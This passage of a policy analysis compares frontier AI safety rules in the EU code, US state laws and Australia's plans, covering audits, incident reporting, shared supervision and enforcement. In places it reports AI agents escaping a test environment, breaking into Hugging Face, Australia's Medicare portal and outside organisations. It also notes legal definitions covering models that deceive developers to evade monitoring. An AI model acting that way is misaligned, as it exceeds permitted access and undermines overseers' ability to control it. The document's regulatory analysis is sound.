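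The same limitation makes the audit compatible with a shared core. The auditor checks the developer against its own framework and asks for no new content, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite anything. Auditing a framework written to the EU code would also be more demanding than auditing one written to the American minimum, because the code requires risk tiers, acceptance criteria and forecasts, which give the auditor definite things to check.

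The audit fails only the first of the four questions, because a company is as likely to break its promises in one country as in another. But the EU code doesn't require a yearly outside audit, so a country that wants one should copy Illinois's wording closely and accept an audit done for Illinois if it covers the framework the company uses at home. If several countries each required their own auditor, they would learn almost nothing from the second auditor's work.

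### Australia's plans

Australia relied on voluntary guidance until 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it had ethics principles from 2019, a voluntary safety standard from 2024 and guidance on adopting AI from 2025. In its national plan of December 2025, the government still preferred voluntary guidance. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. Much of that plan concerns copyright, jobs, and the energy and water that data centres use.

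The duties on frontier developers came on 10 November 2026, along with a new regulator to enforce them. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists all six duties, and the table compares them with the EU code.

| Announced duty | Nearest requirement in the EU code | What a company following the code might still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls during development and deployment | Set a security goal and take measures to meet it | Probably little |
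| Manage serious model risks | Assess four compulsory risks, look for others and decide whether they are acceptable | Depends on which risks Australia names |
| Permit independent evaluations | Engage outside evaluators for each new model, and at least every six months for the most capable, with exceptions | More, if Australia drops the exceptions or chooses the evaluators |
| Report incidents quickly | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Depends on the deadlines and definitions |
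| Publish a safety and security framework | Give the AI Office the full framework; publish a summary only where necessary | Publish the framework |
| Comply with standards as Australia updates them | No direct counterpart; the developer reviews its own framework at least once a year | Follow each Australian update |

Four of the six requirements could end up the same as the EU's or quite different, depending on details that the government has not announced. Only the duty to publish a framework is clearly stricter than the EU's, and California already imposes it. The duty to follow updated standards could matter most in the long run, because Australia's standards will diverge from the EU code unless Australia updates them whenever the code changes.

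Independent evaluation could mean several things. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) quotes Defence Minister Richard Marles as wanting an "independent assessment of AI models". That suggests testing the models themselves, which an Illinois audit does not do. The parliamentary inquiry had asked in October for independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. Resident experts could notice problems that an annual audit would miss, but a developer would struggle to host separate teams from 20 governments. Australia could get most of the benefit by sharing a team with other countries.

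On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. One was to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The review also suggested examining a "failure to prevent" offence, according to EconoTimes. In other fields, such an offence usually makes a company liable for harm unless it took reasonable precautions. The Australian offence would be specific to the country's criminal law, but it need not change the common core, since a court could treat compliance with the EU code as evidence of reasonable precautions.

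The parliamentary committee delivered its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee supported the proposed regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also recommended placing conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia and reserving computing capacity for domestic use.

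It is unclear whether Australia means to align any of this with the EU. Neither EconoTimes' account of the announcement nor Dynamic Business's account of the committee's report mentions the EU code. *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White's summary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, does not mention it either. The EU code also calls the document a "safety and security framework", but the shared name is weak evidence that Australia plans to align with the code.

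The government's general language suggests that it wants independence. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised standards "with our values as the benchmark" in *AI in Australia's interests*. Dynamic Business describes the committee's aim as not simply following bigger AI players. Albanese's warning against handing national sovereignty to "foreign monopolies", in a speech covered by Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, was about companies. None of these statements rules out borrowing from a foreign regulator. Albanese has also called Australia a "first mover", but the EU's duties on the same developers had applied for 15 months by then, and it would be a mistake to set local requirements without considering them.

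The government has not published an estimate of compliance costs, penalty amounts or a date for the frontier legislation, and it has promised more consultation. Alignment would therefore still be easy. The bill could accept the EU framework and model report as the basic documents, ask for a redacted public copy of the framework, and cover access for security agencies in an annex.

### The general case for local rules

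These choices reflect a wider disagreement about how far countries should share rules. People who favour contextualisation, which means fitting rules to local conditions, usually argue that nobody yet knows which frontier safety rules work, and that nobody will find out if every legislature copies the same text. Illinois, for example, is trying a yearly audit. Developers must publish redacted reports, so other governments will be able to see whether auditors catch anything that regulators missed.

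This is a good argument, though the experiments are poor by scientific standards. The same few companies are subject to all of these laws at once, and a developer that improves its security for one regulator usually improves it for everybody, so researchers will have no unaffected group for comparison.

A second argument concerns democratic consent. A country outside the EU that copies the code accepts the EU's judgement of how much risk of a disaster is acceptable, though its citizens have no vote on the code or on the officials who assess it. National processes have problems too. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that an adviser to the Australian Prime Minister marked up the committee's October letter before the committee sent it. Senator David Pocock complained that the committee was serving a political purpose, while its two chairs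 insisted that it was independent. Still, Australian voters can punish a government that meddles with an inquiry, which they can't do to the European Commission.

The objection is stronger for poorer countries. The code's drafters wrote it for the EU market, with little input from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so it reflects the concerns of those who took part. A government in Nairobi might have asked for tests in Kiswahili, or for provisions on models that developers release in countries where no regulator can evaluate a model report. If it adopted the code, its regulator would take on all the paperwork without any influence over the requirements.

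Finally, a mistake in a shared standard affects every country that adopts it. If the code's rule on "safe reference models" exempts a model from outside evaluation and that model turns out to be dangerous, every country that copied the rule will have exempted it too. If their rules had differed, one country might have evaluated the model and found the danger.

### The general case for common rules

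The usual argument for harmonisation is that it lowers costs, and for frontier developers it mostly saves scarce specialists' time. It also produces comparable evidence, which may be more valuable than those savings. If Japan, Brazil and the EU ask for the same test, run with the same methods, a bad result in one place is an immediate warning to the others, and regulators can see whether a new model is riskier than the last. When each country designs its own test, a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in the questions.

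Common rules also help countries with little bargaining power. A developer may skip a market of five million people rather than meet a special requirement, but it would find it harder to justify refusing that country a file it has already sent to Brussels. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, is more confident about his country's position. In a July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, he argued that AI needs Australia's land and energy, so the country "can set the terms". Australia has unusual advantages as a site for data centres, and OpenAI is already involved in building a very large one outside Sydney. Most small countries have nothing similar to offer. Even for Australia, the advantage is limited because other countries also have land and energy, and it is greatest before a company chooses where to build.

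When national rules differ, companies can also train models where conditions are loosest and release them first where no report is required. Governments that want investment have a reason to accommodate them. Shared requirements reduce the scope for this, but only among the countries that adopt them.

### If the common core is a minimum

Most of this disagreement shrinks if countries treat the common core as a minimum that each may exceed. Evidence would still be comparable because everyone would run the core tests. Small countries would also keep their leverage over the core requirements, though companies could refuse a demand in an annex as easily as before. Companies could still look for the country with the fewest annexes, but every participating country would have at least the core rules. The cost savings would last only while annexes are few and governments accept each other's results.

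A drawback of a common floor is that countries could experiment only by adding requirements. Illinois can add an audit, but no country could test whether a lighter system works equally well. Democratic consent is limited in the same way, since a parliament could require more safety than the EU but never less. These limits are easier to defend when the danger crosses borders, because a country that accepted a high risk of an engineered pandemic would be accepting it for its neighbours too.

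Local additions only partly answer the objection from the Global South. Kenya could add its own language tests, but it would have to find the money and staff to run them, and it would still have had no part in writing the core requirements. Only a role in drafting the next version would address that exclusion.

If a common standard is too weak, any country can add requirements, and others can copy them. But if the standard requires useless work, nobody can drop that work without falling below the standard, so scarce specialists everywhere will keep doing it. The EU code lets developers substitute equivalent security measures for the ones it lists. A common core should therefore extend that freedom to the code's other requirements, as long as developers have to show the regulator that the substitute works.

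## Reporting one incident under several laws

Developers can prepare safety frameworks and model reports months ahead, but after an incident they may have to notify four authorities within days, while their engineers are still working out what went wrong. The EU code and the American state laws differ on what counts as a reportable incident, when the reporting period begins and who receives the report.

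### What each regime requires

Commitment 9 of the EU code, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, sets deadlines according to the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law on fundamental rights. The duty to report applies as soon as the developer has good reason to suspect that its model played a role, even an indirect one.

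California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the state laws define it, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
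- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

| | EU code | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | becomes aware of its model's involvement | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | has facts that support a reasonable belief |
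| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | As California | As California |
| Follow-up | Update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amended report | As California | As California |

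The Illinois deadline comes from section 15(c) of the statute, as the Illinois General Assembly published it, and METR gives the same 72 hours.

When a deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. A developer that reads about a death in the news has no EU deadline until it learns that its model may have been involved. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which a company could take to mean the end of its investigation. New York's law (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026) counts from a determination *or* a reasonable belief, but doesn't state which applies if they fall on different days. Illinois mentions only reasonable belief, so a company that meets the Illinois deadline also meets New York's.

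The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but three of the four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents only after harm has occurred. If thieves took a model's weights and threatened to use them against a hospital, the rule would not require the company to give a warning until somebody had been hurt. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but a country copying this rule should extend it to events that are likely to cause death or injury.

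In a first report, the states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. Their reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The EU code requires the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities, but the analysis of root causes can come later. A company that lacks some of the required information notes what is missing and still files on time.

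### Stolen weights and an injured worker

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer covered by all four regimes finds that thieves have copied the weights of its best model. They remove the safeguards and use the model to tamper with a factory robot, which then breaks a worker's arm.

| Hours since the developer found the theft | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The security team confirms that the weights have left the company. The EU's five-day clock starts. No state clock starts, because nobody is known to be hurt. |
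| 30 | Police tell the company about the worker and show it files that appear to come from its model. They expect attacks on other factories. The state clocks start, and so does the EU's 15-day clock if the injury counts as serious. |
| 54 | The 24-hour warning is due under all three state laws. The police already know most of it, but the company should still put it in writing. |
| 60 | Engineers confirm that the attackers used the stolen model. |
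| 102 | Reports are due in New York and Illinois. |
| 120 | The first EU report is due, for the theft. |
| 390 | California's report is due, counting from the call at hour 30. A separate EU report on the injury would be due at the same time, but the company will probably have included it at hour 120. |

A company might argue that California's 15-day reporting period began only at hour 60, when its engineers confirmed the connection. That would give it 30 more hours, which is probably too little to justify a dispute with the state.

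The EU entry at hour 0 is open to dispute. The code names the theft of weights as an example of a cybersecurity breach, but its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could therefore argue that a theft with no known consequences is not yet a serious incident. Reporting the theft is still safer, because the AI Office could answer that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property, or that the five-day deadline would make little sense on the company's reading.

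Small changes to the facts matter more than the deadlines. If nobody had been hurt, the company would not have to report to the states, but the AI Office would probably still expect a report. If the worker had only bruised a hand, the state laws would still apply, because they require only "bodily injury", not serious injury. If the attackers had permanently disabled a power station without hurting anyone, the EU deadline would be two days, but the states would require a report only if the damage met their much higher test for catastrophic risk.

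### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. According to Xinhua, nobody disclosed the breach until September. OpenAI has apologised, and Jason Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents in Australia.

California's law was already in force in June, but it probably did not require a report. The agent entered somebody else's computer system, so OpenAI's model weights were not stolen. The agent may have been out of OpenAI's control, but a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Xinhua's account mentions neither.

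An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but access to a statistics portal is very unlikely to meet the states' threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The other possible ground for reporting is that the agent misled OpenAI to avoid monitoring. The company would have had to report this only if the deception happened outside a test for such behaviour and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Public accounts of the breach do not establish that this happened.

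New York's and Illinois's reporting duties do not start until January 2027. They would probably lead to the same answer because they use the same definition, though their deadline is 12 days shorter.

The argument for reporting is stronger under the EU code, which lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and covers a model's whole life, including development. If the breach qualified and OpenAI learned of its agent's involvement on 30 June, the first report would have been due by 5 July. OpenAI could reply that the AI Act's definition takes priority and that unauthorised access alone is not one of the harms it lists. The answer depends on what the agent did inside the portal and how the AI Office interprets "serious". DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticised the definition for such vague terms.

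Australia would not have learned of the incident even from a prompt report to Brussels, because the EU code requires a developer to inform the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, but not the government of a country outside the EU whose systems the model entered. The public would not have learned of it from a report either. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the legislators who receive them may see redacted versions. The public can expect only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

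The types of incident covered by Australia's planned duty to report incidents quickly will matter more than the deadline. If Australia copied California's definition and cut the deadline from 15 days to one hour, it would probably still not hear about a similar breach. Its definition needs to cover unauthorised access by a model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### Filing everywhere to the strictest deadline

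A company can avoid most of these questions by treating any event that might be reportable under one of the laws as reportable under all of them, and by using the shortest deadline. Staff then have only one rule to remember during an incident, and no regulator can complain that another was told first.

The drawback is that the company will report many events before it understands them. In an invented example, ten developers each investigate 50 suspicious events a year, of which five turn out to be reportable. Each developer can rule out all its false alarms in 15 days, but only 25 of them in three days. A regulator would then receive 50 reports a year under a 15-day deadline, all of them genuine, and 250 under a three-day deadline, 200 of them false alarms. A small office that has to read five reports to find one real incident may start reading all of them less carefully.

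Deaths and thefts of model weights should be rare enough for regulators to handle the reports. Cyberattacks are more likely to produce too many reports, because hackers use general-purpose models every day and the EU code covers incidents in which a model was indirectly involved. The code reduces the number of reports somewhat by letting a company add similar incidents to its report on the first one, provided it meets the first one's deadlines.

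The state forms are also poorly suited to precautionary reports. A company has to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which it can't honestly do if it only suspects that it does. The state laws allow the company to amend the report later but don't require it to, so a false alarm could stay on file uncorrected.

Waiting for certainty is worse when other people are in danger. If the developer in the factory case had waited for its engineers, the police would have had 30 fewer hours to warn other factories. It makes more sense to ask for a few lines early, marked as unconfirmed, and a full report once the company has investigated. The EU code's staged reports come close to this, although the first one must already include seven kinds of information.

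### A shared form and common definitions

Governments can reduce the duplicate paperwork fairly easily. In November 2025, the European Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving systemic-risk models (MLex, 2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that using the template is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file early. The law firm suggests that the template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

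The EU's seven items already include the date and description that the American states ask for. A country could accept the Commission's template and add four fields: the status of the report, the facts that remain unconfirmed, whether the incident involved internal use, and why it qualifies under local law. The country can do this without waiting for other countries, and companies would save work immediately. California already takes reports from developers and the public through its own online portal (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*), but a portal can accept an attachment in another regulator's format.

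Even with a shared form, governments need common definitions to determine when a company has to file it. The most obvious source is the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, sets out 29 criteria for describing what happened. The OECD also distinguishes an AI *incident*, which has caused harm, from an AI *hazard*, which could plausibly lead to harm. The Medicare breach could count as a hazard even if it harmed nobody.

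The European Commission (2025) stated in draft guidance that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible". But Freshfields points out that the guidance applies only to high-risk AI systems, not to the separate reporting duty for systemic-risk models. The OECD framework is also voluntary and sets no deadlines. A country can adopt the framework's terms on its own, but companies will not save much work until the EU or the US states use the same ones.

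Researchers also differ on which incidents to cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries but leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise a model. A reporting system with that scope might miss the theft of a model's weights, when a warning would be most useful. Drafters who borrow a definition should first test it on a few cases like the two above.

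### A single entry point or forwarded reports

With a single entry point, a company files once and the system passes the report to every authority that needs it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed one for the EU, run by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, mainly for reports under cybersecurity and data protection laws. This would help a company whose breach falls under several EU laws, but it would not send reports to authorities in California or Australia.

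The EU needs something similar even for AI. Once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, a developer that builds its model into a recruitment tool, for example, may have to file a second report under Article 73 of the AI Act. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, that report goes to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. The Commission's draft guidance would remove some of the overlap. Latham & Watkins explain that in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, companies would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights.

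Any government can build a single entry point for incident reports to its own AI, privacy and cybersecurity authorities. An international entry point would require countries to agree on who runs it, who may read the reports and whose deadline applies.

A more modest option is for the first regulator that receives a report to forward it to others, subject to the rules on exchanging confidential files. The California and Illinois laws allow officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but do not mention foreign regulators. New York's law refers more broadly to "other governmental entities", which might include them. A country can authorise its own regulator to forward reports abroad, but it can't compel foreign regulators to send reports back.

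It can, however, require the developer to send them, as New York does with reports made under a recognised federal rule. Tarsia, the imaginary country whose law recognises the EU code, could adapt the idea and close the gap that the Medicare case exposed:

> **Section 15. Incidents.** (1) A developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that its model, released or not, has contributed to death or serious injury in Tarsia, or has gained unauthorised access to a computer system in Tarsia that belongs to a public body or an operator of critical infrastructure. (2) The developer may use the European Commission's template and must mark any facts it has not confirmed. (3) A developer that later finds its notice was wrong must correct the notice within five days. (4) If a developer offers a model in Tarsia and reports an incident involving that model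 to a foreign AI regulator, it must send Tarsia's regulator a copy of the report at the same time, if the foreign law permits.

Subsection (1) adds a national trigger but uses the same 72-hour deadline as New York and Illinois, so companies don't have to learn a new one. Subsection (4) gives Tarsia early warning of incidents elsewhere and requires only an email. It might also bring in reports unrelated to Tarsia, and a regulator with two employees may prefer to get only those about deaths, stolen weights and loss of control.

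The clause works only if the developer notices what its model has done. A hospital or ministry may find the intrusion first and not know which company's model was responsible. Tarsia should therefore also accept reports from victims, as California does, and let its regulator ask developers to check their logs.

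## Sharing supervision and keeping up with changes to the code

Two countries with identical rules can still treat the same company differently, because their regulators may interpret the rules differently, see different evidence and put different effort into enforcement. The EU can also revise or replace its code. A government that relies on the code therefore needs a way to work with the officials who apply it and a plan for when it changes.

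### How much interpretation one commitment needs

The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, examines the meaning of Commitment 8, one of the ten commitments in the safety chapter. Measure 8.1 requires the company to divide responsibility for risk internally, as described earlier. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people responsible appropriate resources, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

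It interprets the text by the ordinary meaning of the words, by the surrounding text and related law, and by the purpose of each provision. It also applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a provision so that it has a practical effect). It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

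These methods can produce different answers. Suppose a company gives its risk monitors two staff, a small budget, access to internal documents and a little computing time. It has provided every kind of resource that Measure 8.2 covers, so a court that looked only at the list might find that it complied, while one that considered the measure's purpose might find a breach, because two people can't check the tests on a frontier model. Judges in many countries read laws that carry penalties narrowly, and no court outside the EU has to apply *effet utile*.

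The report does not bind the EU's courts either, but a country that copied the code and ignored such guidance would have to answer the same questions alone. The country could instead require its regulator to consider the Commission's published guidance but let the regulator disagree with it.

Some interpretation of the code is never published. Since August 2025, the AI Office has discussed risk assessment and mitigation with developers in "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission describes as its first tool for assessing compliance. A company might learn in one of these meetings that its tests are too weak, and a foreign regulator could not learn this from reading the code. The Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding, so two developers that follow the same code may have different obligations.

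### Getting the documents

A national regulator that wants to see an EU model report can ask the developer or the AI Office, and the developer is the easier source. In Tarsia, the imaginary country used earlier, Section 12 of the law already requires a company seeking recognition to hand over everything it must give the AI Office under the code. But the company's copy does not show what the AI Office thought of the report.

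The AI Office can't freely share its files with regulators outside the EU. Article 78 of the AI Act protects business secrets and lets the Commission exchange confidential information with these regulators only if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, also bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets in documents it obtains for formal proceedings, except through controlled access for the company under investigation.

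A country cannot get around this through personal contacts on the Act's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office. The panel's 60 independent experts include an Australian, two Canadians and two Americans. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, they serve in a personal capacity and have signed declarations of confidentiality, so the Australian member cannot brief the Australian government on a confidential file.

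A country that expects to rely on the EU should start negotiating a confidentiality arrangement early, because it will probably need secure storage and its own secrecy law first. Until the arrangement is in place, the country can require developers to pass on the AI Office's questions and their own replies, where EU law permits. A small regulator could use these to decide what to examine, such as a model's containment if the AI Office has asked about it repeatedly.

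### Evaluating models together

Documents are only part of the evidence. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Evaluators can get at least as much access as the company's own employees, and the Commission can require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

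Few countries could obtain this much access alone, so they have a reason to share evaluations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes showed in the multilingual exercise described earlier that government testers can divide up the work, but that exercise used open-weight models. For a closed model, somebody needs the power to demand access, and the other participants need permission to see the results. The AI Office has that power, but its confidentiality duties limit what it can share.

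A country could secure the developer's consent in advance by recognising EU work only if the developer agrees that the AI Office may share its evaluation results with the national regulator. That would remove the main objection to sharing, though the AI Office would still have to agree.

A foreign safety institute might also apply to be one of the independent experts whom the Commission appoints. The regulation's independence test covers ties to AI companies, including contracts in the previous 12 months, and does not mention nationality. A call for experts could still exclude foreign bodies. If appointed, the institute would have to keep what it learned confidential.

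The country where a developer is based can block all of this. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive blocking access to Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, for people who are not US citizens. A similar order could prevent evaluators in Brussels or Nairobi from accessing a model, even if their own laws required access. Recognition should therefore depend on whether the regulator has received the evidence, not on whether the company has promised it.

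### What the Hiroshima reports add

Regulators without a confidentiality arrangement can still use public reports. The OECD runs the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations manage AI risks, and launched version 2.0 in May 2026. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), an article on the OECD's website that gives its authors' own views, compares the framework with the EU's rules.

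A mapping by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80 percent of the HAIP questions refer to requirements that the AI Act and the code also cover. Of these, 58 percent match strongly or partly. That is about 46 percent of all the questions, so the 80 percent figure overstates how much of its EU file a company could reuse. The mapping shows how much of a HAIP report a company could base on EU documents, but not how many EU duties a HAIP report would satisfy.

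HAIP reports are public, whereas the EU's most detailed documents go privately to a regulator that can impose fines. HAIP reports can also come from companies that build on or use AI models, as well as from those that develop them. A ministry with three employees could use HAIP reports to compare companies, but it shouldn't accept them as proof of compliance with a law based on the code.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

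By early December 2026, four months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the Commission had asked questions but had announced no formal proceedings or fines against any developer under the new rules for general-purpose models.

The first requests, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, came in late August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes these requests and the dispute that followed.

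Two incidents that summer had made containment urgent. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

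On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission has much stronger tools. In September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an emergency, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach.

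It may not be able to use these powers over the summer's incidents. The AI Act exempts research activities, and legal experts quoted in October doubted that the Act covers incidents during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the experts are right, a country that relies on EU enforcement has little protection against a model that escapes before its release. The country can close that gap by stating in its own law that the duties apply during training and testing.

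### Is the AI Office too slow and too small?

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If 15 companies have systemic-risk models, the upper end of the drafting chairs' estimate, the unit would have fewer than three people per company. The advocacy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

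In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, CeSIA and The Future Society also urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They want the EU to be able to check what companies declare, such as the computing power they used and their models' test scores. These groups campaign for strict enforcement, but the need for such checks is hard to dispute, because the code relies mainly on documents that companies write about themselves.

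Four months is too short to call enforcement a failure. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2025, two years after it opened the case against X. At that pace, an AI investigation opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029. Until then, other countries won't know how strictly the EU intends to apply the code.

For a country with an equivalence clause, weak EU enforcement could mean that nobody checks a model report carefully. The national regulator might approve the report because it assumes EU officials have read it closely, when an overworked official has only skimmed it. Tarsia's law reduces this risk by making it a breach of Tarsian law to fail to carry out a declared measure, so Tarsia's own regulator can punish the failure if it discovers it.

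Small spot checks by several countries can together greatly improve the chance of finding a flaw in a model report. In a hypothetical example, the AI Office has a 30 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw, and ten other regulators each check part of the report, with a 5 percent chance each of finding it. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one regulator finds the flaw rises to 58 percent. The gain would be much smaller if they all read the same chapter, so regulators should agree on who reads what and share their findings.

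### How the code can change

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice, particularly as technical standards emerge, but sets no fixed interval. On 9 October 2026, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well developers can monitor their models, and AI systems that improve themselves. These are likely subjects for a revision, since most of the relevant incidents happened after the drafters finished the code.

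EU law can also change at short notice. The rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, August 2028. A country that had copied the original date into its own law would have had to change the date in less than a week or apply the rules 16 months before the EU.

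A harmonised standard would be a bigger change than a new version of the code, because companies could then no longer rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. Such a standard is unlikely soon. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the main standards that European bodies were drafting in January 2026. These implement the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and delays had already pushed the target for completing them to the end of 2026. Most of the drafts were confidential, so a foreign government may have little warning of what a future standard for general-purpose models will contain.

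The effect on a national law depends on whether it refers to a fixed version of the code or to the current one.

| Change in the EU | Static reference | Dynamic reference |
|---|---|---|
| The EU strengthens the code | Companies follow two versions until the country updates its law | The stronger version applies at once, without a national vote |
| The EU weakens the code | The stronger version stays in force | The weaker version applies at once |
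| A harmonised standard replaces the code | The law cites a text that companies may no longer use in the EU | The law may follow a code that nobody updates |

Tarsia's section 12 uses a static reference that the minister can update. But the minister can adopt only "a later version" of the code, and a harmonised standard would not count as one. Drafters should add harmonised standards to the section now, before companies start preparing their EU documents in a new format.

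### Two failures of recognition

Under a recognition agreement, Switzerland and the EU have long accepted each other's checks on many kinds of product. A new EU regulation on medical devices began to apply on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had rewritten its own law to match, but the EU would not update the agreement without progress on a wider treaty about its relations with Switzerland. The Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty the day the regulation began to apply.

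Recognition for medical devices lapsed, although Swiss and EU rules were nearly identical. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU and relabel their products. Swiss Medtech, their trade association, estimated the cost at 114 million Swiss francs initially and 75 million a year after that. Switzerland kept accepting devices certified in the EU, which it could do without the EU's agreement.

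This is an argument for equivalence over mutual recognition, at least where a country mainly wants to reuse foreign work. Tarsia can keep its clause in force even if its relations with Brussels deteriorate. Its own developers would have no guarantee of similar treatment in the EU. Only a treaty could give them one, and a treaty did not protect the Swiss manufacturers.

The other failure resulted from a court ruling. In 2016 the Commission decided that American companies in a scheme called Privacy Shield protected personal data well enough to receive it from the EU. More than 5,000 companies had joined by July 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the decision. The court found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them.

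The court allowed no transition period. Companies could still use standard contract clauses, another legal route for transferring data, but they had to check whether American law undermined the protection in those clauses. Replacing Privacy Shield took three years.

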